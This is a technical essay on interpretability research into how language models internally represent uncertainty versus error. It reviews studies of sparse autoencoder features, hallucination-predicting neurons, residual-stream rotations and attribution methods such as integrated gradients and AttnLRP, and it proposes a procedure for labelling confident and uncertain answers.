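Small samples also understate high uncertainty. The officer's ten answers were all different, so their entropy is $\ln 10$, the maximum for ten answers, whether the model could have produced twelve different years or two hundred. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared ten-sample estimates with estimates from 100 samples. On biomedical questions, the usual formula had a mean squared error of 1.68 for Llama 3.1 8B, or a typical error of about 1.3, and a ten-sample estimate can't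 exceed 2.3.

McCabe and colleagues reduced that error to 0.80 by estimating how many meanings the sample had missed, a problem ecologists also face when they count species. A standard estimate of how much of the distribution the sample covers is $1 - f_1/n$, where $f_1$ is the number of answers that occur only once in $n$ samples. This gives 90% for Washington and zero for the officer. Because the correction fails when every answer is different, they combined it with an estimate based on how similar the answers are in meaning.

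Drawing the same number of samples for every question is usually enough to sort questions into groups. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) argues that the bias is then a roughly constant offset. That is a little optimistic here, because the shortfall grows with the number of possible answers. It is about $(K-1)/2N$ for a question with $K$ possible answers and $N$ samples, so with ten samples it is 0.05 for two possible answers and 0.45 for ten. This narrows the gap between confident and uncertain questions but mostly preserves their order. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) suggests sampling until the estimate is good enough, which saves money in everyday use. For labelling, however, this would give different questions different biases unless the estimator corrected for them.

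### Why correctness is not a substitute

Sorting answers by correctness would hide the difference that the test is supposed to find, even though it would be convenient because question datasets already come with reference answers. The table shows four ways a model might answer the question about Washington, with correctness based on the most common answer.

| Group | Ten sampled answers | Spread if it follows uncertainty | Spread if it follows error |
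|---|---|---|---|
| Confident-right | 1799 ten times | Low | Low |
| Confident-wrong | 1796 ten times | Low | High |
| Uncertain-right | 1799 four times, six other years once each | High | Low |
| Uncertain-wrong | 1796 four times, six other years once each | High | High |

Answers that are confident but wrong, or uncertain but right, can distinguish the two explanations. Both explanations predict the same result when confident, right answers are compared with uncertain, wrong ones.

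Language models sometimes give wrong answers with high certainty. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that a model answered correctly when asked directly but got wrong when the prompt changed slightly. They tested Llama, Mistral and Gemma models using three measures of certainty: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. On average, the models made between 9% and 43% of these errors with high certainty, depending on the model, dataset and measure. They also gave many correct answers with low certainty.

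Simhi and colleagues set the cut-off between certain and uncertain answers to minimise the number of certain wrong answers plus uncertain right ones. This suited their aim of showing that confident errors exist even under a strict definition, but it would be a bad choice for a test of spread, because it leaves as few answers as possible in the two most informative groups. A fixed probability wouldn't work across models either. About 20% of errors had a certainty of at least 0.5 in their base Mistral model, but at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version.

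The uncertain-right group is hard to fill with questions that ask for a year, because a model that spreads its answers evenly over ten years will usually favour a wrong one. Four-option questions make this easier because a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, but many of the right answers will then be lucky guesses.

Using correctness labels can also change what a result means. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained linear classifiers on hidden states from 16 datasets, including trivia, science, maths and code. The directions for different datasets were often nearly perpendicular, and a classifier trained on one dataset usually did little better than chance on another. The main exceptions were between datasets on related subjects, such as maths word problems. They concluded that models have several distinct representations of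 uncertainty.

But the classifiers learned to predict whether the model's answer was right, so the directions are signs of likely error. A model can fail on trivia because it lacks a fact and on maths because it makes a calculation error, which could produce different directions even if there were only one kind of uncertainty. The poor transfer between datasets is still a good reason to test spread separately for each type of question, since a pattern found with death years may not hold for arithmetic.

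### Separating the features for uncertainty and error

Patel, Chen and colleagues did separate the two properties in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, the study of sparse autoencoder features mentioned earlier. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They used half of its 14,042 test questions to find the features and the other half to check them. They classed the quarter of questions with the lowest option entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and left out the rest.

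The researchers then classified a feature as an uncertainty feature if it was more active for correct but uncertain answers than for correct, confident ones, and as an error feature if it was more active for wrong but confident answers than for correct, confident ones. They classified features that met both conditions as mixed.

To find out what the features do, Patel and colleagues set some of them to zero and removed their contribution from the hidden state at the last token. The effects differed sharply:

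- Removing a single uncertainty feature from Llama's layer 31 cut accuracy by about 10 percentage points.
- They removed 137 error features one at a time, and 68% of them had almost no effect on accuracy.
- For the mixed features, they first selected 55 whose individual removal lowered entropy without hurting accuracy. Removing all 55 together raised accuracy on the held-out questions from 61.91% to 63.01%, and average entropy fell from 0.824 to 0.205. Removing a matched set of random features changed very little.

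The last result is strong evidence that a model can be confident and still be wrong, since the model became far more confident but about 37% of its answers were still incorrect. The evidence for a gain in accuracy is weaker. Llama answered about 77 more of the 7,021 questions correctly. Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.65% to 67.85%, a gain of only about 14 questions, which could easily be due to chance.

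The division into three kinds of feature depends heavily on the cut-off. When Patel and colleagues split the questions at the median instead of using the outer quarters, Llama's uncertainty features fell by 54% (from 700 to roughly 320) and its error features by 65% (from 255 to roughly 90). Its mixed features increased 4.6-fold (from 102 to roughly 470), going from the smallest group to the largest. Gemma's mixed group nearly tripled, though its uncertainty features still outnumbered the rest.

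Sample size probably explains much of this shift. A feature counts as purely about uncertainty if the test for error is not significant, but a test on few examples can easily miss a real difference. Confident wrong answers must be fairly scarce in the lowest entropy quartile, and a median split adds more of them. So the quartile counts probably exaggerate how separate the features are.

Patel and colleagues also tested thousands of features at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, so some error features could be false positives. That would fit with the features' tiny effects and with the near-chance performance of classifiers that used them to predict correctness. However, most error features became mixed features under the median split instead of dropping out, which suggests that at least some reflect a real difference.

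Mixed features predicted correctness better. Three from layer 18 of Llama gave an AUROC of 0.787, and accuracy rose from 62% to 81% when the model answered only the 53% of questions that looked safest. Option entropy, which is computed from the model's output, reached 0.805, so the internal features did not improve on it, although they are available before the run finishes.

### Evidence for shared parts

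*SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025), published a year earlier, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. It tested whether the same parts of a model produce its answers and its uncertainty, using eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and five datasets, mostly about factual recall.

They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe on the model's last hidden state to predict the share of correct answers. They took the probe's output as the model's estimate of whether it can answer correctly. Then they disrupted the model in several ways to see whether the answer and the probe's output changed together.

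One method was causal tracing, with the subject of the question erased instead of garbled. If $m$ is the probability of the right answer's first token and $p$ is the probe's output, their hypothesis predicts that both recover by the same proportion:

$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}}-m_{\text{erased}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{erased}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{erased}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{erased}}}$$

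The fit usually explained more than 60% of the variation in $m$. In 403 of 414 cases, each a single question put to one model, it was significantly better than after shuffling the locations.

Teplica and colleagues also deleted the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at a time (zero-ablation). The change in the probe's output predicted the loss of accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but the median R² was only 0.33. Deleting random sets of layers gave similar results. They concluded that the parts used for answering and for uncertainty are largely, though not entirely, the same.

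The probe's training weakens this conclusion. A model scores zero whether it gives the same wrong answer 32 times or 32 different wrong answers. The probe therefore learned to predict correctness, and its output unsurprisingly fell when accuracy did. Causal tracing also left out questions where the right answer's first token had a probability of 5% or less. This was sensible because there was hardly any correct recall to trace, but it removed many of the confident errors in which uncertainty and correctness differ most.

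The two studies conflict much less than their conclusions suggest. Teplica and colleagues disrupted entire layers, or the whole hidden state at one position. Patel and colleagues removed individual features, and their autoencoder for each layer of Llama has 32,768 of them. One layer can easily contain features related to uncertainty and others related to error, so deleting the layer would disturb both.

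The tasks also differ, since causal tracing used only factual recall and the feature study used only multiple choice. Both studies included MMLU, but the layer-deletion results on it varied widely across seven models, with R² ranging from −0.50 to 0.73 and a median of 0.18. A negative R² means that the prediction did worse than using the average. The case for shared parts is thus weakest on the dataset where Patel and colleagues found separate features.

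A direct test would delete layers and measure how much the sampled answers vary, without using correctness. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that uncertainty and error involve many of the same layers but partly different features. A test of spread that scores individual units should therefore label uncertainty and error separately.

### A labelling procedure

These results suggest the following procedure for a test of spread:

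1. Choose one type of question and keep the prompt fixed. Analyse death years, coordinates and multiple-choice questions separately.
2. Sample 20 answers to each question at temperature 1. Generate one more answer by greedy decoding, and use this answer for judging correctness and computing importance scores. McCabe and colleagues similarly sampled at temperature 1 to measure uncertainty and at 0.1 to get a best guess. For multiple choice, read the option probabilities directly.
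3. Put the answers into a standard form by extracting years, rounding coordinates or clustering free text. Check a sample of the clusters by hand, including some with long answers.
4. Compute the entropy. For years and coordinates, also compute the variance or average squared distance, and check whether the main result holds with both.
5. Label the lowest quarter confident and the highest quarter uncertain. If more than a quarter of the questions have zero entropy, pick the confident group from them at random. Repeat the analysis with a median split.
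6. Draw 20 new samples for the selected questions and drop any that no longer belong in their group. This removes many that got there by luck.
7. Mark the greedy answers right or wrong and check about 100 by hand. When Teplica and colleagues did this, automatic marking agreed with a person on 98 of 100 trivia answers but only 86 of 100 answers to questions from web searches. Most of the mistakes were right answers marked wrong because of their format.
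8. Compare uncertain-right with confident-right answers to test for an effect of uncertainty, and confident-wrong with confident-right answers to test for an effect of error. Report the size of all four groups.

The labels should be final before anyone computes an importance score. Otherwise it is too easy to keep adjusting the cut-offs until a difference in spread appears.

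## Choosing which parts of the model to score

After labeling the answers, researchers choose which parts of the model or its input to score for importance. Wang and colleagues scored the coordinates of one hidden state. They could have scored feed-forward neurons, sparse autoencoder features, attention heads or the tokens of the question. The choice matters because the number of important features can change a lot depending on what is scored, even when the model's computation stays the same.

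### Hidden-state coordinates

Coordinates are the obvious parts to score first because every model has them, reading them takes no extra training, and together they hold everything that one layer passes to the next at a given token position. However, their axes are largely arbitrary.

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, $h = (4, 0)$, and the weights for "1799" are $w = (2.5, 0)$. The logit is 10 and the scores are (10, 0), so there is one important coordinate. Now rotate both vectors by 45 degrees:

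$$R=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Rh\approx(2.83,\ 2.83),\qquad Rw\approx(1.77,\ 1.77)$$

The scores are now (5, 5). The logit is still 10 and the model gives the same answer with the same probability, but the importance is split equally between two coordinates instead of concentrated in one.

Larger vectors allow much bigger changes. For any hidden state and weights that give a positive logit, one rotation puts the whole logit on a single coordinate, and another divides it equally among all of them.

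*SliceGPT* (2024) proves that such a rotation of a transformer's hidden state leaves the output unchanged if the neighbouring weight matrices are adjusted to compensate. This works in Llama models because their normalisation step divides the vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) used this to remove extreme values from the hidden states of Llama 2 models, which made the numbers easier to store at low precision. Repeating Wang and colleagues' masking experiment on a rotated model could easily give different percentages, even though the rotated model produces the same outputs as the original.

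Counting coordinates is meaningful only if training treats some directions differently from others, which it does to some extent. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached unusually large values. Kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are common, was far above 3 in the model's own coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. Yet rotating the weights of a version with simplified normalisation barely affected how well it predicted text, so the model's performance doesn't depend on using those particular coordinates.

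Elhage and colleagues suspected that favoured coordinates come from Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the choice of axes. Later experiments support this. According to *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain gradient descent had no favoured coordinates. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that, on a matrix-fitting problem, a rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size but didn't change the gradient descent solution beyond rounding error.

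The favoured coordinates are therefore real, but at least partly a by-product of the training algorithm. They also don't match between models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine versions of a small model, Pythia-70m, trained from different random starting points, and found that their hidden states differed by what looked like random rotations.

A random rotation of the coordinates is a useful control for a test of spread, and it takes little compute. Suppose each score is a coordinate's value times its gradient. With thousands of coordinates, the shape of the scores after a random rotation depends almost entirely on the angle between the hidden state and the gradient. If the difference in spread between confident and uncertain answers disappears after the rotation, it depended on the particular coordinates that training favoured. If the difference remains, the angle alone would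 have shown it, so measuring the spread was unnecessary.

### Very large activations

A few of the favoured coordinates take extremely large values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found these values in Llama 2 7B at just two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on a full stop or line break. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeats the usual definition of a massive activation, which is a value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median.

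Massive activations hardly depend on the question. Replacing them with their averages does little harm, although setting them to zero severely damages the model. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the hidden state at a token where they appear keeps nearly the same size and direction from then on, whatever the input. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the appearance of massive activations to a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward network.

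Milder outliers seem to be very common. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found a few coordinates 10 to 100 times the median in every transformer it examined. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) showed that such coordinates dominate measures of how similar two hidden states are.

They could dominate a measure of spread in the same way. Suppose a confident answer has one coordinate that scores 10, while an uncertain answer has ten coordinates that score 1 each. If we add a coordinate that scores 90 to both, it supplies 90% of each total, and both answers look highly concentrated, even though the remaining 10% is spread over ten times as many coordinates in the uncertain answer.

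Outliers could also create a difference in scores if some prompts end in a full stop and others in a name, because massive activations may then appear at the scored position in only some of them. All prompts should therefore end with the same token. It also helps to score each coordinate's deviation from its average, and to report results with and without the outliers. Zeroing the outliers inside the model is a bad idea because normalisation divides by the length of the whole vector, so removing one huge value rescales all the others.

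### Feed-forward neurons

Neurons don't have the rotation problem, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. For example, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so it changes (3, −3) to (3, 0). But if we first rotate (3, −3) by 45 degrees, we get about (4.24, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (3, −3) again. The rotation changes the result, so the axes are part of how the network works.

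Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer and 458,752 in total. The main objection to counting them is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and earlier work found. Ten important neurons could represent ten separate pieces of information or one piece spread over ten neurons. Neuron scores also leave out the attention heads' direct contributions.

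The best-known result about neurons and wrong answers seems at first to contradict the claim about spread. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can predict whether it will hallucinate, meaning that it gives a plausible but false answer. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron $j$, they measured

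$$\text{CETT}_j = \frac{\lVert h^{(j)}\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $h^{(j)}$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the output of its feed-forward network and $h$ is the whole output. They averaged this over the tokens of the answer and trained a classifier with a lasso-type penalty. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-neurons.

The researchers then tested the classifiers on new questions with one sampled answer each. Half of the answers were right and half were wrong. The table compares these classifiers with ones that use the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

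| Model | Neurons used per 100,000 | Accuracy on trivia, H-neurons | Accuracy on trivia, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 78.4% | 61.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1 | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 76.9% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 83.6% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 82.7% | 68.4% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, that is only about nine neurons. The result usually carried over to biomedical questions and questions about invented things, but this model's accuracy on the latter was 43.1%, worse than guessing.

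The classifier learned to predict correctness rather than uncertainty, because its labels don't record whether the wrong answers agree. The same is true of the probe that Teplica and colleagues trained. The number of H-neurons also depends on the strength of the penalty, which Gao and colleagues chose using the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's trivia performance with those neurons switched off. CETT measures how much a neuron adds to its layer's output, which may have little to do with the answer.

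Later studies found that the chosen neurons are far from unique and that similar classifiers perform much worse on new subjects. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B with three sets of questions. It selected only 4 to 10 of the model's 348,160 neurons each time, and these predicted errors well on trivia and biomedical questions. But 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. When Cavus and colleagues switched to a ridge-type penalty, which shares weight among similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection stayed at the top of the ranking. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained similar classifiers on six subjects in five models. The average AUROC was 0.783 when a classifier was tested on the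 subject it was trained on, but only 0.563 on a different one.

The strongest evidence against a small, special set of neurons comes from *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which tested three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of medical questions. Classifiers that used a single layer detected wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86, and classifiers that used 500 randomly chosen neurons from that layer did almost exactly as well. Hand-picked neurons had a clear advantage only in groups smaller than about 50. A lasso-type classifier for Llama 3.1 8B kept 3,046 neurons from one layer, compared with about nine from the whole model in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different questions and penalty settings, which is a reason not to treat either number as the size of a mechanism.

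Vankadaru and colleagues also tried to reduce errors by changing the activity of the most predictive neurons. None of their 16 comparisons showed a significant benefit over controls, and stronger interventions didn't help. A few comparisons included fewer than 50 wrong answers and could have missed a real effect, but the others had more statistical power.

The paper does not address a weakness in its detection results, which pool four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron-7B, one of the medical models, got 74% of answers wrong on one set of exam questions but only 5% on an automatically generated set. Based on the published error rates, a detector that identified only the source of a question would have an AUROC of about 0.77 for Meditron-7B and 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA-7B, close to the 0.80 and 0.77 that the actual classifiers reached. Random neurons may well be good at recognising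 the format of a question, so the results for these two models are weak evidence of how the signal for errors is distributed. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are much better evidence, because the source alone would give about 0.67 and the classifier reached 0.86.

### Few predictive neurons, many contributing ones

A few neurons can predict errors even if thousands contribute to each answer. One reason is redundancy. Suppose 100 neurons always have the same activity and each adds 0.1 to the logit. All 100 contribute equally, but a classifier needs only one of them because the others add no information. The lasso would keep only one or a few.

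A neuron's importance score can also be unrelated to how well the neuron predicts errors. For example, a neuron might respond to unfamiliar names without affecting which year the model picks. It would predict errors well but have an importance score near zero. Another neuron might add the same large amount to the logit of every answer, which would give it a high importance score even though it would not help predict errors.

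H-neurons are therefore not evidence for or against the claim that uncertain answers use more features. To test it, researchers have to score each neuron's contribution to the answer and compare how the scores are distributed.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder turns a hidden state $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the hidden state from them:

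$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d$$

The full set of features is called the dictionary. Each feature has a direction $d_i$, which is a column of $W_d$. A simple importance score for feature $i$ is $f_i\,(d_i \cdot g)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the hidden state.

Features are often easier to interpret than neurons. They also solve the rotation problem, because rotating the hidden state and the dictionary together leaves every activation and score unchanged. But the count now depends on the dictionary, much of which researchers choose.

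One choice is how many features can be active at once. In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained several transcoders for Gemma 3 4B. Transcoders are a type of feature dictionary that predicts a feed-forward network's output from its input. They left 5.1% of the variation in the output unexplained with 32 active features, and 5.4% with 256. Because the fit was almost the same despite an eightfold difference in active features, it can't be used to determine how many features the model actually uses.

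Another choice is the size of the dictionary. In a larger dictionary, several narrow features often replace one broad feature. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) called this feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*. A small dictionary might have one feature for eighteenth-century people, and a larger one might have separate features for eighteenth-century soldiers, politicians and Americans. The count stays at one if a name activates only one of these features, but it doubles if the name activates two, as an American soldier's could.

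Splitting could produce the predicted result by itself. A large dictionary may have a feature for Washington, who appears often in training text, but it is unlikely to have one for an obscure officer. An answer about Washington could then depend on a single feature while an answer about the officer depends on several general ones, even if the model used equally many directions for both. This is speculative, but comparing dictionaries of different sizes would test it. If the gap in dispersion between confident and uncertain answers changes sharply with dictionary size, the gap partly reflects the dictionary.

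The features also miss part of the hidden state. When researchers use transcoders to trace a computation, they usually add the missing part back as an error term so that the model's output doesn't change. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this term is different for every input. It can also contain many units. Suppose an answer draws equally on 20 directions and the dictionary contains only 12 of them. Counting features gives 12, or 13 if the error term counts as one more unit. If the dictionary is worse at representing obscure people, answers about them will look more concentrated than they are. Researchers should report the error term's share of the total score separately for confident and uncertain answers.

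Feature counts from different studies are hard to compare. *HalluSAE* (2026) describes a critical set containing 0.076% of features, but the researchers chose that size by taking the top 100 of 131,072. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Gemma had about 11 times as many uncertainty features as Llama, even though its dictionaries were half the size.

### Input tokens

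Scores for input tokens show which parts of the question mattered. They are the easiest to understand, and researchers can check them by deleting or replacing words. They don't depend on a dictionary or on the axes of the hidden state.

Token scores depend on how the tokeniser splits words. "Washington" is probably one token, but a rare surname may be four or five. Suppose each name supplies 80% of the total score in its own prompt. The common name counts as one important token and the rare name as several, each with a smaller share. Since models tend to be less certain about obscure people, this alone could make the scores for uncertain answers look more diffuse. Adding up the scores within each name or phrase fixes most of the problem.

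Token scores measure how importance is spread over the input, not over the model's neurons. Saynova and colleagues found that models rely less on the name when they guess than when they recall a fact, but the information from the name could still pass through one neuron or a thousand.

### Attribution graphs of right and wrong answers

Some researchers have mapped how units affect each other, as well as scoring each unit separately. In an attribution graph, the nodes are units such as tokens and features, and the links show how much each node contributes to the next, up to the model's output.

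In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) built computational graphs for individual reasoning steps in Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced each feed-forward network with a transcoder, traced the contributions to the output at the end of the step, and kept the parts that accounted for about 80% of the influence. A classifier then used the graph's properties to predict whether the step was wrong.

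| Task | AUROC from graphs | Best AUROC from other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| School maths problems | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The graphs contain information about errors, but less about spread than one might hope. On the maths problems, right and wrong steps differed significantly in the number of active features and in density, the share of possible links that are present. The paper plots the distributions without giving averages, and its text doesn't specify which group had more active features. The transcoders allow exactly 128 active features per layer at each position, and the software keeps at most 4,096 features in a graph, so the design partly fixes the counts. The classifier also used the probability and entropy of the model's output, so its AUROC doesn't depend only on the graph's shape.

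The patterns were specific to each task. A classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUROC of only 0.57 on maths problems, and one trained on maths problems did slightly worse than chance on logical expressions. In one example, the model multiplied too early in an arithmetic expression. When Zhao and colleagues set a very active feature associated with multiplication to zero, the model solved the problem correctly. The error seems to have come from one overactive feature rather than many weak ones.

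Two other studies do report a direction, and in both the wrong answers are more concentrated. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers that Llama 3 8B gave from retrieved passages on each of three datasets. The graphs for right answers were deeper and had more links, while those for wrong answers depended more on a few central nodes. These graphs group features by token position, so they mainly show how evenly the model used the text. The questions required facts from more than one passage, so it is unsurprising that right answers drew on more of the text.

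The other study, by Damianos and colleagues, used Gemma 3 4B and included 150 answers to questions about images. The entropy of the feature activations was 3.75 for right answers and 3.71 for hallucinated ones, equivalent to about 42 and 41 equally active features. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, and a classifier that combined the entropy with four other graph measures had an AUROC of only 0.68. The paper calls the measure "contribution entropy", but it is calculated from how active the features are, not how much they contribute to the answer.

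None of these studies separates uncertain answers from wrong ones, so they don't refute Wang and colleagues. But in two of them, a rule that treats diffuse scores as a sign of an unreliable answer would have flagged the more reliable answers.

### Which unit and which layer to use

The best unit depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | Unit | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating Wang and colleagues' experiment | Hidden-state coordinates | Handle outliers separately and repeat after random rotations |
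| Testing whether uncertain answers draw on more of the network | Feed-forward neurons | Repeat with highly correlated neurons grouped together |
| Finding out what information the model uses | Sparse autoencoder features | Use at least two dictionary sizes and report the error term |
| Finding out which words matter | Input tokens | Add up scores within names and phrases |

Neurons are the best choice for the main test because they are part of the model's own computation and don't require training a dictionary. A result that also appears with autoencoder features would be much more convincing, since neurons and autoencoder features distort the count in different ways.

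The evidence doesn't favour one layer. Wang and colleagues used layer 25 of 32. Vankadaru and colleagues detected errors best between layers 10 and 17, and Guo and colleagues found that models used layers 8 to 18 more for right answers than for wrong ones. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, the differences between confident and uncertain answers were negligible in the first third of the network and largest in the last third. A sensible plan for a 32-layer model is to choose a few layers in advance, such as 8, 16, 24 and 31, and report the results for all of them. Testing every layer at the 5% level would produce one or two false positives on average even if spread were unrelated to uncertainty. Coordinate counts from different layers shouldn't be added together, because each layer passes on most of the previous hidden state and the total would count the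 same information repeatedly.

The token position also has to be the same for every answer. Vankadaru and colleagues compared the 50 most predictive neurons at two positions and found an overlap of at most about 3% in every model. Zhao and colleagues detected arithmetic errors better at the end of a step than just before it, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.86. By the end of the step, though, the model has already generated its answer and can use it as input. To find out what produced the answer, researchers should score the position just before the first token on which the sampled answers differ. If a Llama 3 model's sampled answers are 1799 and 1796, that is the position of the token "179".

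## Computing importance scores and checking them

The standard scoring methods agree when the output is a plain weighted sum of the units. One more realistic step is enough to make them disagree. Llama models normalise the last hidden state before multiplying it by the output weights. Suppose the state has two coordinates, (3, 4), and the weights for "1799" are (10, 5). A simplified normalisation divides the state by its length, which is 5, so the logit is

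$$z = \frac{10\times 3 + 5\times 4}{5} = 10$$

The table shows how four methods score the two units.

| Method | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one unit at a time | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Gradient times activation | 2.4 | −2.4 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps from zero | 8.6 | −8.6 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The model and the answer are the same in every row, but the importance is either entirely on unit 1, equal and opposite on the two units, or split 60 to 40 between them. Any measure of spread will reflect these differences.

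### Removing one unit at a time

The most direct method sets a unit to zero, runs the model again and records how far the logit falls:

$$R_i = z(h) - z(h_{[h_i=0]})$$

In the example, removing unit 2 lowers the weighted sum from 50 to 30, but it also shortens the state from 5 to 3. The logit stays at 10, so unit 2 gets a score of zero.

Redundancy causes a similar problem. If two neurons carry the same fact and the model uses whichever is more active, removing either one changes nothing, so both seem unimportant. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, warn that the result depends strongly on how many features are removed at once. The model may well have more redundant neurons for a well-known fact than for a guess, which would distort the comparison between confident and uncertain answers.

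Removal takes less computation than it sounds for the last token's hidden state. The usual objection is that every unit needs its own run, but a token can't influence the tokens before it, so each run only has to send the last position through the remaining layers again. In Llama 3.1 8B, that means sending 4,096 altered copies of the layer-25 state through seven of the 32 layers, which takes roughly as much arithmetic as processing a 900-token prompt. Scoring all 458,752 neurons this way would take about 250 times as much.

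### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient times activation needs only one forward and one backward pass for all the units together:

$$R_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_i}$$

The gradient measures how the logit responds to a very small change in a unit. In the example, a small increase in unit 2 raises the weighted sum but increases the state's length by a larger proportion, so the logit falls and the score is negative. At the last hidden state, the positive and negative scores always sum to almost exactly zero, even when the model is certain of its answer, because doubling every coordinate would leave the normalised state, and so the logit, unchanged.

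Gradients also get noisy in deep networks, and they miss units whose effect has levelled off. If a unit has pushed an internal signal to its maximum, increasing the unit's value further changes nothing, so its gradient is zero even though removing the unit would change the answer.

Integrated gradients deals with levelling off by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline state $h'$ to the real one:

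$$R_i = (h_i - h'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z}{\partial h_i}\Big(h' + \alpha(h-h')\Big)\,d\alpha$$

With the exact integral, the scores sum to the difference between the logits at $h$ and $h'$. Software approximates the integral by averaging over steps, often between 20 and 200, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass.

In the example, the scores should sum to 10 with a baseline of zero, but 20 steps give a sum of zero. Normalisation keeps the logit at 10 along almost the entire path, so the rise from zero happens in a tiny interval next to the baseline, which the steps miss. Taking more steps doesn't help much, because the exact scores depend on the small constant the software adds to avoid dividing by zero. Comparing the sum of the scores with the actual difference in logits will reveal the problem, and using the average hidden state as the baseline should usually avoid it.

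A different baseline also changes what the scores mean, since they describe how a question differs from a typical one. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method depends on choices like this. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

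### How AttnLRP divides the output

Wang and colleagues used AttnLRP, a method that Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues introduced in *AttnLRP* (2024). It starts with the logit as the total relevance and works backwards through the model, dividing the relevance among the inputs of each operation using a rule that depends on the operation.

**Linear layers.** Each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the output:

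$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}x_i}{z_j+\varepsilon}\,R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the input, $W_{ji}$ is its weight, $z_j$ is the output and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If an output of 10 is the sum of 6 and 4 and has a relevance of 5, its inputs receive 3 and 2.

**Activation functions.** A function such as ReLU has one input and one output, so all the relevance goes to the input.

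**Products.** When two numbers are multiplied, each receives half of the product's relevance. This happens when attention weights multiply the vectors that a head moves between tokens, and in Llama's feed-forward networks, where one set of numbers gates another by multiplying it.

**Softmax.** Attention heads use softmax to turn raw scores $x_i$ into weights $s_i$. If relevance $R'_i$ arrives at weight $i$, the raw score receives

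$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i\sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

For example, raw scores of 2 and 0 give weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If each weight receives a relevance of 1, the raw scores receive −1.52 and 0. The total relevance falls from 2 to −1.52, and the remaining 3.52 goes to a bias term that belongs to no unit.

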